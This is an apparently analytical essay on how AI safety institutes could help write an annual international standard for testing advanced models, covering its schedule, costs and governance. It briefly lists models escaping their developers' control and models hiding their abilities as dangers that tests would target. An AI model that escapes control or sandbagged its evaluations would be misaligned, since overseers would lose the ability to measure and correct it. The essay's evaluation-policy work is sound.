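Governments began creating AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that the institutes' expertise and funding could make standards better and quicker to write. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways to involve the institutes, based on responsiveness (how quickly a group can write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely people trust and accept the standards), and expertise (technical knowledge of AI).

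| Who would take part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

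These ratings are one paper's judgements, and some are debatable. The paper rates the Seoul group's legitimacy as low but writes that the group's exclusivity might only "slightly" reduce its legitimacy. It also assigns methods for interpreting models to the slowest group, although it cites NIST's view that this subject needs more basic research before anyone standardises it.

The ratings are based on the assumption that a group has to give up some legitimacy to be quick. 3GPP largely avoids this trade-off, because its member companies supply the expertise, and standards bodies in America, China and elsewhere adopt the result. The paper similarly proposes that the Seoul group could write a standard and then submit it to SC 42. This looks more practical than asking SC 42 to write the first draft, provided SC 42's other members can still change the standard.

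The institutes have since moved in a different direction. The American institute was renamed in 2025, with "standards" replacing "safety" in its name. The British one is now the AI Security Institute and still measures what advanced models can do. The paper warned that most institutes, including the British one, would need broader mandates to write standards. Roberts and Ziosi found in 2025 that the institutes' links with the formal standards bodies were still weak. The EU's AI Office, which the paper counts as a similar body, has come closest to the proposed role by organising the code of practice.

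### A standard issued every October

An annual standard for testing advanced models could combine these ideas. Suppose a new edition came out every 1 October, in time for the next year's audits. The schedule for the 2028 edition might look like this:

| Date | Milestone | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Work opens | Nothing yet; members propose tests and try them |
| 1 January 2028 | Scope freeze | Which dangers the edition covers and what each test must detect |
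| 1 May 2028 | Method freeze | What access testers get and how hard they try to bring out a dangerous ability |
| 1 August 2028 | Procedure freeze | The exact steps and scoring |
| 1 October 2028 | Publication | The machine-readable format for results |

In August and September, two laboratories would independently run the whole procedure on the same models. If their results differed, the committee could correct the instructions but not add a new test. Work on the 2029 edition would begin on 1 July 2028, so work on the two editions would overlap for three months. After publication, the committee would approve corrections every quarter.

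The scope could start with the dangers listed in the Illinois law: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. Every edition would have to cover each danger, either with a test or with the interim duty for developers to publish their own methods. The committee could defer tests of several agents working together and tests for models that hide their abilities. It could also let governments set the maximum acceptable risk.

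The standard would set rules for writing and checking test questions, but it would not include the questions themselves, to keep them out of the models' training data. Government institutes would keep the questions secret and replace some of them every quarter.

The 48 experts with votes might each spend half their time on this, which equals 24 full-time posts. Another six people could run the secretariat, and ten could carry out the trials. If each of these 40 posts cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $12 million a year. Ten large developers could each pay $1.2 million of that, or 0.24% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Independent experts would probably be harder to find than the money, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

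The biological test would probably miss its freeze date. If 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without a model's help, testers would need two groups of about 290 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 30% with a model's help, at the usual 5% significance level. Developers could not repeat such a trial for every new model. The committee would have to use written questions instead, and argue about how well the answers predict success in a laboratory.

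The standard would also be slow to cover new dangers. A proposal that just made the scope freeze would appear in the standard nine months later, and one that just missed it would take 21 months. The average is 15 months, much shorter than the 34 months calculated earlier for 3GPP. But if the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 13-fold in 15 months. The quarterly questions could keep existing tests difficult enough, but the committee would need an emergency procedure to cover a danger it had left out of the scope.

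Hacking tests are more likely to be ready, because a tester can see whether a model has broken into a practice network. A realistic first edition would contain those tests, a common report format, rules for conducting other evaluations, and interim duties for biological weapons and loss of control. Auditors could then compare developers' hacking results directly, but for the other dangers they would still depend largely on methods the developers had chosen.

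### Would speed produce weaker rules?

An annual deadline could favour the largest developers, because a company with twenty people working on standards can respond to every draft within days and a charity with one part-time expert can't. When time runs short, the easiest way to finish is to drop whatever the most powerful members oppose. CEN-CENELEC chose already active experts to finish its late drafts, which was efficient but left less room for newcomers. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that members from poorer countries often abstain because they can't take part fully.

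The best reply is that delay favours the same companies, because they can afford to send staff to meetings for years and mostly follow rules they wrote themselves until there is a standard. A bad compromise also does less damage in an annual standard, because the committee can correct it the following year, while under ISO's normal review cycle it might remain in place for five years.

That reply assumes the next edition will be stricter, but the same companies will be there to oppose it. The committee could make requirements difficult to weaken by keeping each one unless 35 of the 48 members voted to relax it. This rule would need an exception for tests that no longer measured anything, or developers would waste time on them. The committee could also guarantee a minimum public comment period, so that late drafting did not reduce the time outsiders had to respond.

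Smaller AI companies need protection too, because a standard that changes every year is expensive to follow. Illinois applies its framework and audit requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts most newcomers. A small developer with a dangerous model is also exempt from the audit, although it must still report serious incidents.

These safeguards depend on paying the independent members. If nobody will pay them, the objection is right. A government would then do better to appoint independent experts to write the rules, as the EU did for its code of practice, than to hurry a committee dominated by developers.
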